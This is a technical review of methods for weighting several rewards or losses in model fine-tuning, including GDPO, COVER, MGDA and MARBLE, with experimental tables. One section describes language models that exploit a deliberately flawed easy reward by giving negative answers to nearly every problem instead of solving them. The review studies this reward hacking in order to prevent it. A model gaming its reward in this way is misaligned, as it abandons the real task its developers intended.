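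On a plot of L_2 against L_1, models with the same weighted loss lie on a straight line. The best model for those weights lies where the line last touches the front as it moves towards the origin. Here the front bulges away from the origin, so the line last touches it near one of the ends. *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (2019) gives the general rule that weighted sums find only the convex part of a front. When all the losses are convex, they can find the whole front.

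### When the limit matters

In *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) worked out when this limit applies to linear networks with one shared layer and a separate output for each prediction task. If the shared layer has at least as many units as tasks, the network can reach the lowest loss on every task at once, and any positive weights lead there. With fewer units, the tasks compete for capacity. The attainable losses then form several surfaces, and a balanced Pareto optimal point can lie in a valley where surfaces meet, which no weighted sum can reach.

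For a shared layer with a single unit, Hu and colleagues show that weighted sums reach the whole front if the signs of some tasks' best predictions can be reversed so that no two tasks' predictions are negatively correlated. Under mild technical assumptions, this condition is also necessary. Two tasks always meet it, since reversing one task's predictions turns a negative correlation positive. With many tasks, the condition is very unlikely to hold.

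Hu and colleagues tested three tasks that violate the condition, each of which was to predict a torque in a robot arm. Training with 100,000 random sets of weights produced networks that were mostly good at one or two tasks, and left much of the centre of the front empty. MGDA, run with exact gradients, ended in the centre. They do not take this result as a reason to recommend MGDA, and they doubt that any single algorithm overcomes the limit in every case.

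A large language model has far more units than there are rewards, which suggests that it will rarely lack the capacity to do well on all of them. But some rewards conflict whatever the model's size. For example, no model can give a complete answer to a dangerous question and also be harmless.

For those conflicts, a better argument uses randomness. If a system uses θ = −1 half the time and θ = 1 the other half, both its expected losses are 0.49, lower than the balanced model's 0.63. Hu and colleagues show that mixing networks this way makes the front convex, so weighted sums can reach all of it. A language model already samples its responses at random, and its expected reward is the average of their scores, weighted by their probabilities. If it could assign any probability to any response, its front would be convex too. Real models can't fully do this, though large ones presumably come closer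 than small ones.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, argue instead that the limit is especially serious in reinforcement learning for language models, because the rewards depend on the parameters in a highly non-convex way. This dependence can make training harder, but it does not imply that the front itself is non-convex.

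Even when fixed weights allow a compromise, they may not select it. In the mixed example, equal weights give both extremes and every mixture of them the same total reward, so the weights don't determine which mixture training produces. A KL penalty breaks such ties in favour of the mixture closest to the reference model.

### Normalising each reward before adding them

In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the under-optimisation under fixed weights to the way GRPO adds up the rewards before normalising the total. For two responses to one prompt and two rewards that are each 0 or 1, totals of 0 and 1 give advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 (using the sample standard deviation). Totals of 0 and 2 give the same advantages, although the better response has earned both rewards instead of one.

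GDPO normalises each reward separately, adds the results with the chosen weights and then normalises the sum over the whole batch. For total rewards of 0 and 2, the advantages before the batch normalisation are −1.41 and 1.41. Training still needs only one backward pass, so the change adds almost no computation. Normalising each reward separately also makes the rewards' units irrelevant, much as P-GAPO does by scaling the gradients.

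GDPO does not recover every distinction that GRPO loses. Suppose two of three responses earn only reward 1 and the third earns only reward 2. Each response's rewards total 1, so GRPO produces no signal. Liu and colleagues write that GDPO gives non-zero advantages in this case, but with equal weights the two normalised rewards are exact opposites, so they cancel.

On a tool-calling task with rewards for correctness and format, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO reached 32.8% accuracy, compared with 30.2% with GRPO. The share of correctly formatted outputs was 80.7% with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. All figures are averages over five runs.

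The mathematics experiments used one reward for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens, with equal weights. The length reward was much easier to earn. With both methods, the 1.5-billion-parameter model earned it almost every time after about 100 steps, while correctness fell. GDPO later recovered more of the lost correctness. These are the results on AIME, a difficult competition:

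| Model | Accuracy before training | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, GDPO | Over-long answers before training | Over-long answers, GRPO | Over-long answers, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

GDPO did better than GRPO on both rewards, but all three models ended less accurate than they began. The 2024 AIME has only 30 problems, so a gap of 3 points is about one problem. The smallest model was more accurate with GDPO on all four other benchmarks. For the two larger models, GRPO was slightly ahead in four of the eight comparisons and GDPO in three.

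### Lowering a weight, or attaching a condition to the reward

A developer who cares more about correctness than length would naturally lower the length weight. Liu and colleagues tried this on the 7B model, keeping the correctness weight at 1. Lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of over-long AIME answers by at most 1.3 points. The share clearly rose only when the length weight was lowered to 0.25.

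Hard problems probably explain this. If every sampled answer to a problem is wrong, the responses all get the same correctness reward and differ only in their length reward. GRPO's division by the standard deviation then cancels the length weight. GDPO preserves the weight, but nothing opposes the length reward on such problems, so lowering the weight may do little more than slow the change in length.

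Granting the length reward only for correct answers worked better, because length then gives no signal on a problem that the model always gets wrong. For the same model on AIME:

| Length reward goes to | Accuracy, GRPO | Over-long answers, GRPO | Accuracy, GDPO | Over-long answers, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any short answer | 50.2% | 2.1% | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Short answers that are also correct | 53.3% | 29.2% | 57.7% | 12.3% |

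With GDPO, the model now ended above its initial 55.4%, and its share of over-long answers was still far below the initial 85.6%. The weight also began to work as intended. Lowering it from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of long answers.

### Covariance with the total score

*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* offers a way to predict which rewards a weighted sum will harm. Let s be the weighted score of a response, and suppose that one update multiplies the probability of every response by exp(ηs) and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. For a small step size η, the expected value of reward m then changes by about

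η × Cov(r_m, s), where Cov(r_m, s) = w_1 Cov(r_m, r_1) + … + w_M Cov(r_m, r_M).

The covariance is computed over the responses to each prompt, then averaged over prompts. Its sign has the same meaning as the sign of d·g_i, but computing it requires only scores, not separate gradients.

Suppose accuracy, conciseness and clarity each have a weight of 1/3. One response is correct but long and unclear, and another is wrong but short and clear, so their total scores are 1/3 and 2/3. If they are equally likely, the covariance of accuracy with the total is ½ × ½ × (1 − 0) × (1/3 − 2/3) ≈ −0.083, so accuracy falls. It keeps falling until the wrong response has replaced the correct one.

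In an experiment with the same three rewards, Qwen2.5-1.5B reached a final accuracy of 0.36 on MATH-500 with equal weights, and 0.54 when accuracy was the only reward. The results depend heavily on the model, however. On Qwen3-1.7B, most of the study's weighting methods improved all three rewards, although equal fixed weights did not.

The covariance explains only part of this. With equal weights, accuracy on Qwen2.5-1.5B fell from a peak of 0.50, although its covariance with the total reward was negative on fewer than 1% of training prompts. The paper's explanation is that the formula covers only a single step. But a series of steps with positive covariance should still raise accuracy, so the cause is more likely something the formula leaves out. For example, raising the probability of one response also changes the probabilities of others, because they depend on the same parameters.

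The paper's remedy, COVER, starts from fixed weights and raises a reward's weight when its covariance is too low. It tracks a running average c_m of the covariance between reward m and the advantages that drive the update, and sets

w_m ← w_m × exp(η_w × max(0, target − c_m)).

A reward keeps its weight when its covariance reaches its target, and no weight falls before rescaling. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, setting the covariance target for accuracy to 0.40 raised final accuracy from 0.358 to 0.435. Accuracy ended 0.101 below its peak instead of 0.149, but conciseness fell from 0.959 to 0.859. A target of 0.15 didn't help.

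The covariance of accuracy was usually between 0.05 and 0.16 and never reached 0.40, so COVER raised the accuracy weight at every step, to 74% of the total by the end. At that setting, COVER works much like a schedule that gradually favours accuracy, and a simple one might have done as well. COVER also failed to prevent a collapse on a summarisation task, where summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4.

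### Weights that follow the gradients

Lu and colleagues change the weights during training without solving a min-norm problem. Their gradient-based rule is

w_i ← w_i × exp((η/μ) I_i), with I_i = g_i·(g_1 + … + g_K),

after which they rescale the weights to sum to one. Here K is the number of rewards, η a learning rate and μ a constant that damps the changes. I_i is the squared length of g_i plus its inner products with the other gradients, so a reward gains weight if its gradient is long or agrees with the rest.

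In the running example, with g_1 = (10, 0) and g_2 = (−0.6, 0.8), I_1 is 94 and I_2 is −5. With η/μ = 0.01, one update moves the weights from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.73 and 0.27, and progress on reward 2 falls from −2.5 to −4.1. MGDA would move the weights the other way, to 0.06 and 0.94. The rule avoids MGDA's stall because a nearly finished reward has a short gradient and loses weight, but it does not protect a reward whose short gradient conflicts with a long one.

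Lu and colleagues prove that the weights cannot collapse completely. If no gradient is longer than C, and the values of η/μ sum to at most ℓ over training, the ratio of any two weights grows by a factor of at most exp(2KC²ℓ). This limit is loose. With three rewards (K = 3) and C = ℓ = 1, it is about 400, so a weight that started at one third could fall to about 0.001. With a constant learning rate, ℓ grows with the length of training, so the limit eventually becomes too loose to be useful.

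They trained Qwen3-8B on Math500 for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. The weight on conciseness, which the model learned quickly, soon fell to about 0.2, and most of the difference went to accuracy. Each figure below averages the best checkpoints of a run, and REINFORCE is a simpler policy gradient algorithm than GRPO:

| Weights and learning rate | Accuracy, GRPO | Tokens, GRPO | Clarity, GRPO | Accuracy, REINFORCE | Tokens, REINFORCE | Clarity, REINFORCE |
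|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal fixed weights, decreasing rate | 0.830 | 861 | 0.960 | 0.760 | 1,336 | 0.850 |
| Dynamic weights, decreasing rate | 0.836 | 650 | 0.980 | 0.802 | 1,202 | 0.868 |
| Equal fixed weights, constant rate | 0.832 | 687 | 0.935 | 0.798 | 872 | 0.994 |

Dynamic weights beat fixed weights at the same learning-rate schedule. In the paper's other main experiment, shown in the last row, fixed weights came close with GRPO and did much better on length and clarity with REINFORCE. So training settings mattered about as much as the choice of weights.

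That other experiment tested a second method, which multiplies all rewards by a common factor of 0.5 to 2, depending on whether the latest checkpoint extends the Pareto front. GRPO's normalisation should cancel any common factor. Even so, the GRPO results differed from those with fixed weights by up to 0.018 in accuracy and 82 tokens in length, which gives an idea of how much such runs vary by chance.

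### When an easy reward takes over

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, studied what happens when a secondary reward is much easier to earn than the main one. In one experiment, a mathematics model earned one reward for a correct answer and another, deliberately flawed, for any negative answer. Only about 5% of the problems have a negative solution. The table gives the share of held-out problems that the model solved in at least one of four attempts, and the share of its answers that were negative:

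| Training | Solved, Qwen3-1.7B | Negative, Qwen3-1.7B | Solved, Qwen3-4B | Negative, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0% | 0.7% | 7.6% | 0.5% |
| Correctness only | 48.1% | 3.6% | 63.4% | 3.9% |
| Equal weights | 2.6% | 99.9% | 4.1% | 100% |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 4.0% | 99.9% | 61.6% | 4.1% |
| Each reward normalised separately | 3.3% | 99.9% | 2.1% | 100% |
| Flawed reward only for correct answers | 49.4% | 3.3% | 63.2% | 4.1% |

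With equal weights, giving up raises the total reward, so this collapse is not a failure of optimisation. A negative answer always earns 1 point, while an honest attempt earns 1 only if it succeeds. Normalising each reward separately, the main step in GDPO, did not help.

A smaller weight on the flawed reward kept it from taking over in the larger model but not in the smaller one, Qwen3-1.7B. There, lower weights delayed the takeover, but every run, with weights from 0.1 to 0.5, ended with nearly all answers negative. The cause is again GRPO's normalisation on hard problems. If one of eight responses earns only the flawed reward and the other seven earn nothing, that response's advantage is √7 ≈ 2.65, whether the weight is 0.5 or 0.001.

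Without the division by the standard deviation, a small weight should help more. In a simplified model, Li and colleagues find that training then favours correct answers whenever the ratio of the smaller weight to the larger is below the success rate. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would meet this condition on problems that the model solves more than 11% of the time, but not on harder ones.

Even a reward without flaws can dominate training. In another experiment, the second reward was for answers under 200 tokens, and weights of 0.9 and 0.1 failed on both models. Qwen3-4B ended up writing nine-token guesses and solved 21% of the problems. The 4,000-token limit in the GDPO experiments did less damage, presumably because a full solution often fits within it.

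The remedy in the last row of the table resembles the conditional length reward. A response scores 1 if it earns both rewards, ½ if it is only correct and 0 otherwise. With brevity as the second reward, Qwen3-4B trained this way solved 58% of the problems with answers averaging 175 tokens, compared with 63% and 310 tokens when it was trained on correctness alone.

Li and colleagues decide which reward should come first by training briefly on each one alone and choosing the one that moves the model least from its starting point. In all their settings, this was correctness. The method assumes that one reward should take priority, which is not obvious for a pair such as helpfulness and harmlessness.

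### The cost of insisting that every reward improves

In theory, MGDA would resist such a takeover, because with exact gradients and small enough steps it never sacrifices correctness to improve another reward, but it also requires the flawed reward to improve. The protection is less certain in practice, since MGDA also lost accuracy in the experiments of *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*.

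On a problem that the model can't solve, it can replace a wrong positive answer with a wrong negative one without reducing correctness. As long as wrong positive answers remain, a common descent direction can include this change. Once all the wrong answers are negative, learning to solve another problem with a positive solution would reduce the number of negative answers. The two rewards can then no longer improve together, so MGDA stops, even if the model still gets many problems wrong.

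Some remedies for lopsided weights make this worse. If the solver leaves out rewards that give no signal, a batch with no correct answers trains the model on the flawed reward alone. With two rewards, normalised MGDA gives the flawed one half the weight, and a weight floor means it always has some influence.

Gradients show only how to raise a reward, so no rule that chooses weights from them can detect that the reward is flawed. A developer who wants every reward to improve should include only those worth improving even when the main goal isn't met. A reward such as brevity is safer as a bonus given only for correct answers. But such a bonus varies on fewer prompts, so its gradient will more often be zero or mostly noise, which min-norm solvers handle badly.

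## Measured comparisons of adaptive and fixed weights

By 2022, researchers in multi-task learning, where one network learns several tasks at once, had published many methods for combining gradients, and most papers reported better results than with fixed weights. Three larger studies then repeated the comparisons with more careful tuning, and fixed weights did about as well or better. Fewer studies have compared adaptive and fixed weights using rewards for text or images, and their results are mixed. In the study where adaptive weights gained the most, much of the improvement came from normalising each reward separately.

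### The challenge from multi-task learning

The simplest baseline is the sum of the losses with every weight equal to 1. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* compared it with MGDA, random weights and three other gradient-combining methods, including PCGrad, which removes from each gradient the part that conflicts with another. The study tuned regularisation (measures against overfitting) and chose checkpoints on validation data before computing test scores. On images of two handwritten digits, the facial attributes of CelebA and the street scenes of Cityscapes, no method clearly beat the sum. The CelebA results came from only three runs per method, so they can't rule out small differences.

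The study also covered reinforcement learning, which is closer to reward fine-tuning. A simulated robot arm had to learn 10 or 50 manipulation tasks, and again no method significantly beat the sum. Earlier work had reported a clear win for PCGrad on these tasks, but that advantage disappeared once the baseline had a larger store of past experience and better reward normalisation. A run on 50 tasks took about 15 hours with the sum and more than a week with MGDA or PCGrad.

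According to the study, gradient-combining methods reduce overfitting because they stop early. MGDA can stop at any Pareto stationary point, which includes every point where the gradient of the summed loss is zero and many others. On CelebA without other regularisation, the summed gradient was still large late in MGDA training, and the training loss was higher than when minimising the plain sum of losses. This is direct evidence that MGDA can leave losses under-optimised in an ordinary network. It did no harm there because the network was overfitting, and minimising the plain sum but stopping earlier worked equally well. In reward fine-tuning, the KL penalty already limits how far the model moves, so falling short of attainable reward is more likely to do harm.

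Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, argue that equal weights are often a poor choice, but some set of fixed weights matches whatever the adaptive methods achieve. They trained small models to translate from English into French and Chinese. For the fixed-weight baseline, they tried nine mixtures of the two languages at each of six learning rates, 54 training runs in all. MGDA, PCGrad and the other adaptive methods reached the trade-off curve that these runs traced but did not get beyond it. In most runs, the adaptive methods' weights barely changed during training, so the methods behaved much like fixed weighting.

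Fixed weights did better than adaptive methods on French and Romanian. The dataset had 41 million French examples but only 610,000 Romanian ones, so a model could easily overfit the Romanian data. A fixed mixture of about 30% Romanian and 70% French gave the best test results on both languages. The adaptive methods settled near equal weights and generalised significantly worse.

On Cityscapes, the loss for labelling objects was about ten times the loss for estimating depth. Most of the best fixed-weight runs gave the labelling task a weight below 0.2, and the adaptive methods did significantly worse than these runs. This seems to contradict the plain sum's good results on the same dataset. One likely reason is that *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization* chose the best checkpoint separately for each metric, which can hide an imbalance that a single model would show.

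Xin and colleagues also tested spending MGDA's extra computation on a deeper network instead. Their translation model trained at 11.5 steps per second with fixed weights and 4.8 with MGDA. A network four times as deep trained at 5.5 steps per second with fixed weights, and the deeper networks improved performance on both languages.

Royer, Blankevoort and Ehteshami Bejnordi (2023), in *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale*, searched for fixed weights automatically. They trained 12 models in parallel and, every few epochs, replaced the worst with copies of the best that had slightly different weights. They then trained a new model with the weights they found. On DomainNet, which has six kinds of image from photographs to quick drawings, a small network reached an average accuracy of 48.0% with these weights and 46.8% with equal weights. CAGrad and PCGrad reached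 42.8%, although their inventors did not design them for several kinds of image. On CelebA, the best searched weights, equal weights and four adaptive methods all scored between 91.18% and 91.28%. MGDA was not among the reported methods.

The same study found that gradient conflicts are a poor predictor of performance. Conflicts often became more frequent towards the end of training while the loss was still falling, and models with few conflicts did not reliably do better. The best fixed weights also changed little between smaller and larger networks of the same family, so a developer can search for weights on a small model first.

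The way a study implements fixed weights can also affect its result. Xin and colleagues set the share of each language in the training data instead of weighting the losses. The two approaches give the same gradient on average, but Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Upsample or Upweight?*, proved that weighting the losses produces noisier gradients. In their translation experiment with Czech and Romanian, the variance of the gradient's length was 2.25 with weighted losses and 0.62 with adjusted sampling. Sampling converged faster, but made overfitting on the smaller language more likely. DPO with a separate dataset for each reward allows either approach, but when several reward models score the same response, the developer can only weight the scores or losses.

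### Replies, and a re-test in 2025

One reply to these studies is that MGDA needs one training run, whereas tuned fixed weights may need dozens. Xin and colleagues themselves call their grid search computationally prohibitive. Another reply is that no fixed weights can reach some balanced compromises, as Hu and colleagues showed, although Royer and colleagues did not see this problem in practice.

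Some of the studies also tested modified versions of MGDA. Sener and Koltun's code divides each gradient by the product of its length and its loss before solving for the weights. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization* took MGDA's gradients with respect to the shared representation in its image experiments and with respect to the parameters in its robot experiments. Using the shared representation is a shortcut that can lose the guarantee of improving every task.

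Yang, Ikemura and colleagues (2025), in *AutoScale*, repeated the comparison with newer methods and a much larger driving dataset, NuScenes, on which one run takes 156 hours. The table shows the average percentage by which the shared network did worse than separate networks for each task, so negative numbers mean that it did better:

| Method | NuScenes (2 tasks) | Cityscapes (3 tasks) | NYUv2 (3 tasks) |
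|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1.14 | 10.62 | 0.97 |
| Best of 20 sets of fixed weights | −0.44 | −1.42 | −6.73 |
| MGDA | 5.57 | 22.88 | 0.11 |
| FairGrad, a newer gradient-combining method | 0.67 | 0.65 | −6.35 |
| AutoScale, weights that equalise gradient lengths | 0.65 | 0.20 | −5.85 |

The best fixed weights came first on all three datasets, ahead of every adaptive method in the study. MGDA's result on Cityscapes is almost entirely due to its neglect of one task, separating individual objects, where its error was 17.8, compared with 10.6 for the separate network. It slightly beat the separate network at labelling the scene (67.3% against 66.7%). On NYUv2, MGDA favoured surface normals and did worse on segmentation, as it did in the experiments of Fan and colleagues.

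However, finding the best fixed weights took twenty training runs. On NuScenes, an MGDA step took 2.6 times as long as a fixed-weight step, so the search used about as much computation as eight MGDA runs. The best of the twenty results also partly reflects luck if the choice and the final score use the same data. FairGrad came close to the best fixed weights on NYUv2 in a single run, so the evidence against adaptive methods in general is weaker than the evidence against MGDA.

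To see why some fixed weights work well, Yang and colleagues also compared 19 sets of weights and found that those giving the weighted gradients similar lengths did best. Their method AutoScale therefore estimates suitable weights during the first fifth of training and then keeps them fixed. The version in the table needed no search and did better than equal weights in every case. This suggests that much of what multi-task learning needs is a correction for scale, which doesn't have to change at every step.

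### MORL-Prompt: an early test with language rewards

Jafari, Mekala and colleagues (2024), in *MORL-Prompt*, used MGDA to train a small network of 3.1 million parameters that wrote five-token prompts for a language model. The language model's own parameters stayed fixed, so this was not fine-tuning. In one task, GPT-2 turned modern English into Shakespearean English, with rewards for preserving the content, matching the style and sounding positive. In the other, a small T5 model translated German into English, with rewards for similarity in meaning to a reference translation, overlap with its wording (BLEU) and positive sentiment.

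They compared MGDA with three ways of merging the scores into one reward. These were the average, the product, and the hypervolume, which measures how much of the space of possible scores a set of outputs covers. The results are averages over three seeds:

| Method | Style task: content | Style task: style | Style task: sentiment | Translation: content | Translation: BLEU | Translation: sentiment |
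|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 19.6 | 79.3 | 38.3 | 32.1 | 32.0 | 46.4 |
| Product | 34.6 | 57.8 | 35.1 | 33.0 | 31.7 | 46.5 |
| Hypervolume | 25.4 | 67.9 | 38.8 | 31.2 | 30.5 | 48.7 |
| MGDA | 22.4 | 66.5 | 38.1 | 31.5 | 31.9 | 46.0 |

On the style task, MGDA raised the content score by 2.8 points compared with the average reward, but lowered the style score by 12.7 points. On translation, it scored slightly lower than the average reward on all three measures. Jafari and colleagues conclude that rewards based on the product or hypervolume balance the objectives better than searching for directions that improve all of them.

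Multiplying the rewards works because a response that scores near zero on any one of them gets almost no combined reward, however well it scores on the others. This is similar to giving a brevity bonus only to correct answers.

Jafari and colleagues chose each method's checkpoint by the highest average product of the scores, which favours the product in this comparison. Each MGDA update used outputs for a single input sentence, so noise in the gradients probably distorted MGDA's weights. They tested only an equally weighted average, so the experiment doesn't show whether a larger weight on content would have corrected the imbalance.

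### MGDA-Decoupled on UltraFeedback

Vári-Kakas and colleagues compared MGDA-Decoupled with equal weights in DPO training on the four UltraFeedback objectives. They fine-tuned two models that had already learned to follow instructions, Gemma-2-2b and Qwen2.5-0.5B. GPT-4o then compared each model's responses to about 15,000 held-out prompts with the highest-rated responses in the dataset. The net win rate in the table is the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses:

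| Model and method | Instruction following | Honesty | Helpfulness | Truthfulness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, before training | 4.7 | 5.1 | 17.7 | 11.3 | 13.8 |
| Gemma, equal weights | 5.9 | 5.2 | 19.1 | 11.9 | 14.8 |
| Gemma, normalised MGDA | 4.7 | 5.1 | 17.9 | 11.0 | 14.4 |
| Gemma, MGDA-Decoupled | 6.6 | 5.6 | 19.4 | 12.2 | 16.0 |
| Qwen, before training | −57.4 | −45.2 | −61.4 | −54.9 | −64.1 |
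| Qwen, equal weights | −53.4 | −44.5 | −57.4 | −51.7 | −60.1 |
| Qwen, normalised MGDA | −52.7 | −42.6 | −56.8 | −51.0 | −60.1 |
| Qwen, MGDA-Decoupled | −52.0 | −43.7 | −57.1 | −51.4 | −59.4 |

On Gemma, MGDA-Decoupled beat equal weights by 0.3 to 0.7 points per objective and by 1.2 points overall. On Qwen, it led by 0.3 to 1.4 points per objective and by 0.7 overall.

The significance tests compare each method with the starting model, not with the other methods. On Gemma, MGDA-Decoupled was the only method with a significant overall gain, of 2.3 points before rounding. GroupDRO, which raises the weight of objectives with high losses, gained 1.5 points. That gain was not significant, so MGDA-Decoupled's 1.2-point lead over equal weights probably isn't either. On Qwen, every method significantly improved overall quality. The tests resample the prompts, so they don't measure how much results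 vary between training runs.

Vári-Kakas and colleagues point out that MGDA-Decoupled beat equal weights on all four objectives with both models, and suggest that it ends closer to the Pareto front. These eight wins are closer to two independent comparisons than to eight, because one judge scored the same responses on all four objectives and a generally better response tends to win on each of them. Normalised MGDA did worse than equal weights on every objective with Gemma and better on every objective with Qwen, which also suggests that differences of this size are unreliable.

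They give several reasons for the small effects. The starting models were already good, which left little to gain. The four preference datasets contain the same prompts and responses, and some objectives, such as honesty and truthfulness, overlap in meaning. All the DPO gradients also share a pull towards the reference model, which makes them more alike. That pull was strong here because β had to be at least 0.5 to keep training stable.

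All of these would leave a min-norm solver with little conflict to resolve. If they are correct, the experiment provides little evidence about rewards that conflict strongly, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. It also didn't include plain MGDA, so it can't show how that method compares with equal weights.

### MARBLE against fixed weights

MARBLE's results on five image rewards allow a more detailed comparison. MARBLE differs from ordinary training on a summed reward in two main ways, since it computes a separate advantage for every reward and then adapts the weights. Zhao and colleagues also trained a version with separate advantages and equal weights, which helps to separate the two effects. Training did not use the last three scores in the table:

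| Training | OCR | GenEval | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | CLIPScore | ImageReward | UniReward | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed reward | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.300 | 21.53 | 0.267 | 1.16 | 3.04 | 6.15 |
| Summed reward, double weight on GenEval and OCR | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.285 | 21.06 | 0.271 | 1.19 | 3.13 | 5.91 |
| Separate advantages, equal weights | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.346 | 22.64 | 0.272 | 1.45 | 3.42 | 6.55 |
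| Separate advantages, adaptive weights (MARBLE) | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.355 | 22.62 | 0.283 | 1.52 | 3.45 | 6.59 |

Most of the improvement in general image quality did not require adaptive weights. On the three scores not used in training, separate advantages with equal weights achieved 81% to 93% of MARBLE's gain over the summed reward. They also achieved all of the gain on PickScore and most of it on HPSv2.1, but only about a third on CLIPScore.

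The pattern is reversed for the two specialist rewards, GenEval and OCR. Separate advantages with equal weights lowered GenEval from 0.92 to 0.86 and OCR from 0.91 to 0.89. Adaptive weights then raised them to 0.93 and 0.96. These two gains of 0.07 are probably not noise, since GenEval differs by only 0.01 between the paper's two sets of results for the default setting.

Differences in scale are a likely reason for the drop. GenEval and OCR scores can vary much more between images than HPSv2 or CLIPScore scores, so the specialist rewards may dominate the plain sum. Normalising each reward separately removes this advantage. With equal weights, the three general rewards then have 60% of the total weight, and they tend to favour similar images. MARBLE's solver counteracts this by giving less weight to rewards with similar gradients.

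Fixed weights might have achieved the same results. The run with fixed weights of 1:1:1:2:2 did worse than MARBLE on every score, but it applied the double weights to the summed reward, in which the specialist rewards may already have had too much influence. A more informative test would apply them to the separate advantages, or fix each reward's weight at its average value from a MARBLE run. Without such a test, we can't tell whether the specialist rewards needed weights that change during training or just larger ones.

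Two other results weaken the case for adapting the weights throughout training. Recomputing the weights at every step gave better GenEval and OCR scores than equal weights, but worse scores on all six measures of general quality. Zhao and colleagues got the best results by using adaptive weights for most of training and equal weights for a short final stage. They suggest that the adaptive stage helps with difficult rewards and the final stage consolidates all of them.

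People also preferred MARBLE's images. Twenty participants rated 30 images from each method on a scale from 1 to 5. MARBLE's images averaged 4.41 for image quality, compared with 2.79 for the summed reward and 3.58 for a hand-designed schedule that trains on the rewards in stages. Zhao and colleagues do not claim statistical significance. The participants did not rate images from the version with separate advantages and equal weights, so the study doesn't show how much of the preference is due to the solver.

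### How often MARBLE's rewards conflict

Zhao and colleagues report that the weighted-sum update conflicts with at least one reward in 80% of batches, while MARBLE's update never does. The 80% figure comes from only five batches, four of which had a conflict, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to 99%.

The weighted sum in this measurement is the average of the five separate gradients, so the figure describes training with separate advantages and equal weights better than it does the summed-reward baseline. Averaged over the rewards, the equal-weight update aligned slightly better with the gradients than MARBLE's did (cosine 0.46 versus 0.40). It aligned worse only for the reward it served least (−0.13 versus 0.37).

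The theory predicts MARBLE's conflict rate of zero when the solver and the measurement use the same batch. A more informative test would compute the update on one batch and measure how often it conflicts with gradients from another, which would show how much sampling noise weakens the protection.

### What a fair test needs

A fair test has to separate several changes that most papers make at once. With at least three rewards, the following training runs would do so:

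| Training run | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|
| Summed reward, tuned fixed weights | The result of standard practice |
| Separately normalised rewards, equal weights | The effect of normalising the rewards |
| Separately normalised rewards, tuned fixed weights | The best result without adaptation |
| Unit-length gradients, equal weights | The effect of normalising the gradients |
| Plain MGDA | The effect of min-norm weights alone |
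| Normalised MGDA | What the solver adds to gradient normalisation |
| Fixed weights equal to MGDA's average weights | Whether it helps to change the weights during training |

A comparison of MGDA with fixed weights needs at least three rewards, because normalised MGDA always gives two rewards equal weights. The rewards should include a pair that conflicts strongly and one that the model can nearly maximise early in training, since MGDA and fixed weights should differ most in these cases. Few existing experiments are close to this design. For example, GAPO's main comparison has no run with equal fixed weights, and RACO's covers several weight settings but not MGDA.

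All methods should get the same total compute. For fixed weights, that total should include the search for the weights, which a developer can do with less compute by using a smaller model first. For MGDA, it should include the extra backward passes. If an MGDA step takes 2.6 times as long as an ordinary one, the fair comparison is with two or three fixed-weight runs, one longer fixed-weight run, or a fixed-weight run on a larger model.

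Each method also needs the same tuning and several seeds. Xin and colleagues found that a coarse choice of learning rates caused six to seven times as much variation in the results as different seeds did, so repeating runs with new seeds isn't enough if one method had a better learning rate. Published error rates for MGDA on CelebA range from 8.25% to 10.82%, while MGDA and fixed weights differed by only 0.3 points in Xin and colleagues' tests. Some of the published figures probably come from the validation data used to choose the checkpoint, which makes them look better than test results.

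The weights used to average the scores can also determine which method comes out ahead. In the translation experiment, MGDA beat PCGrad when French counted for 90% of the score, but lost when the two languages counted equally. A better comparison would cover the full range of trade-offs or use evaluation weights fixed before training. The final scores should come from people or from judges that were not used in training.

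Finally, each run should record its weights and the first-order progress d·g_i on every reward, using the update d after the optimiser has transformed it and gradients g_i from a fresh batch. If the weights hardly change, the method is close to fixed weighting. If d·g_i is small but positive for every reward while one of them could still improve a lot, MGDA is probably stalling. If d·g_i is often negative, noise or the optimiser has removed the guarantee that justified using MGDA.
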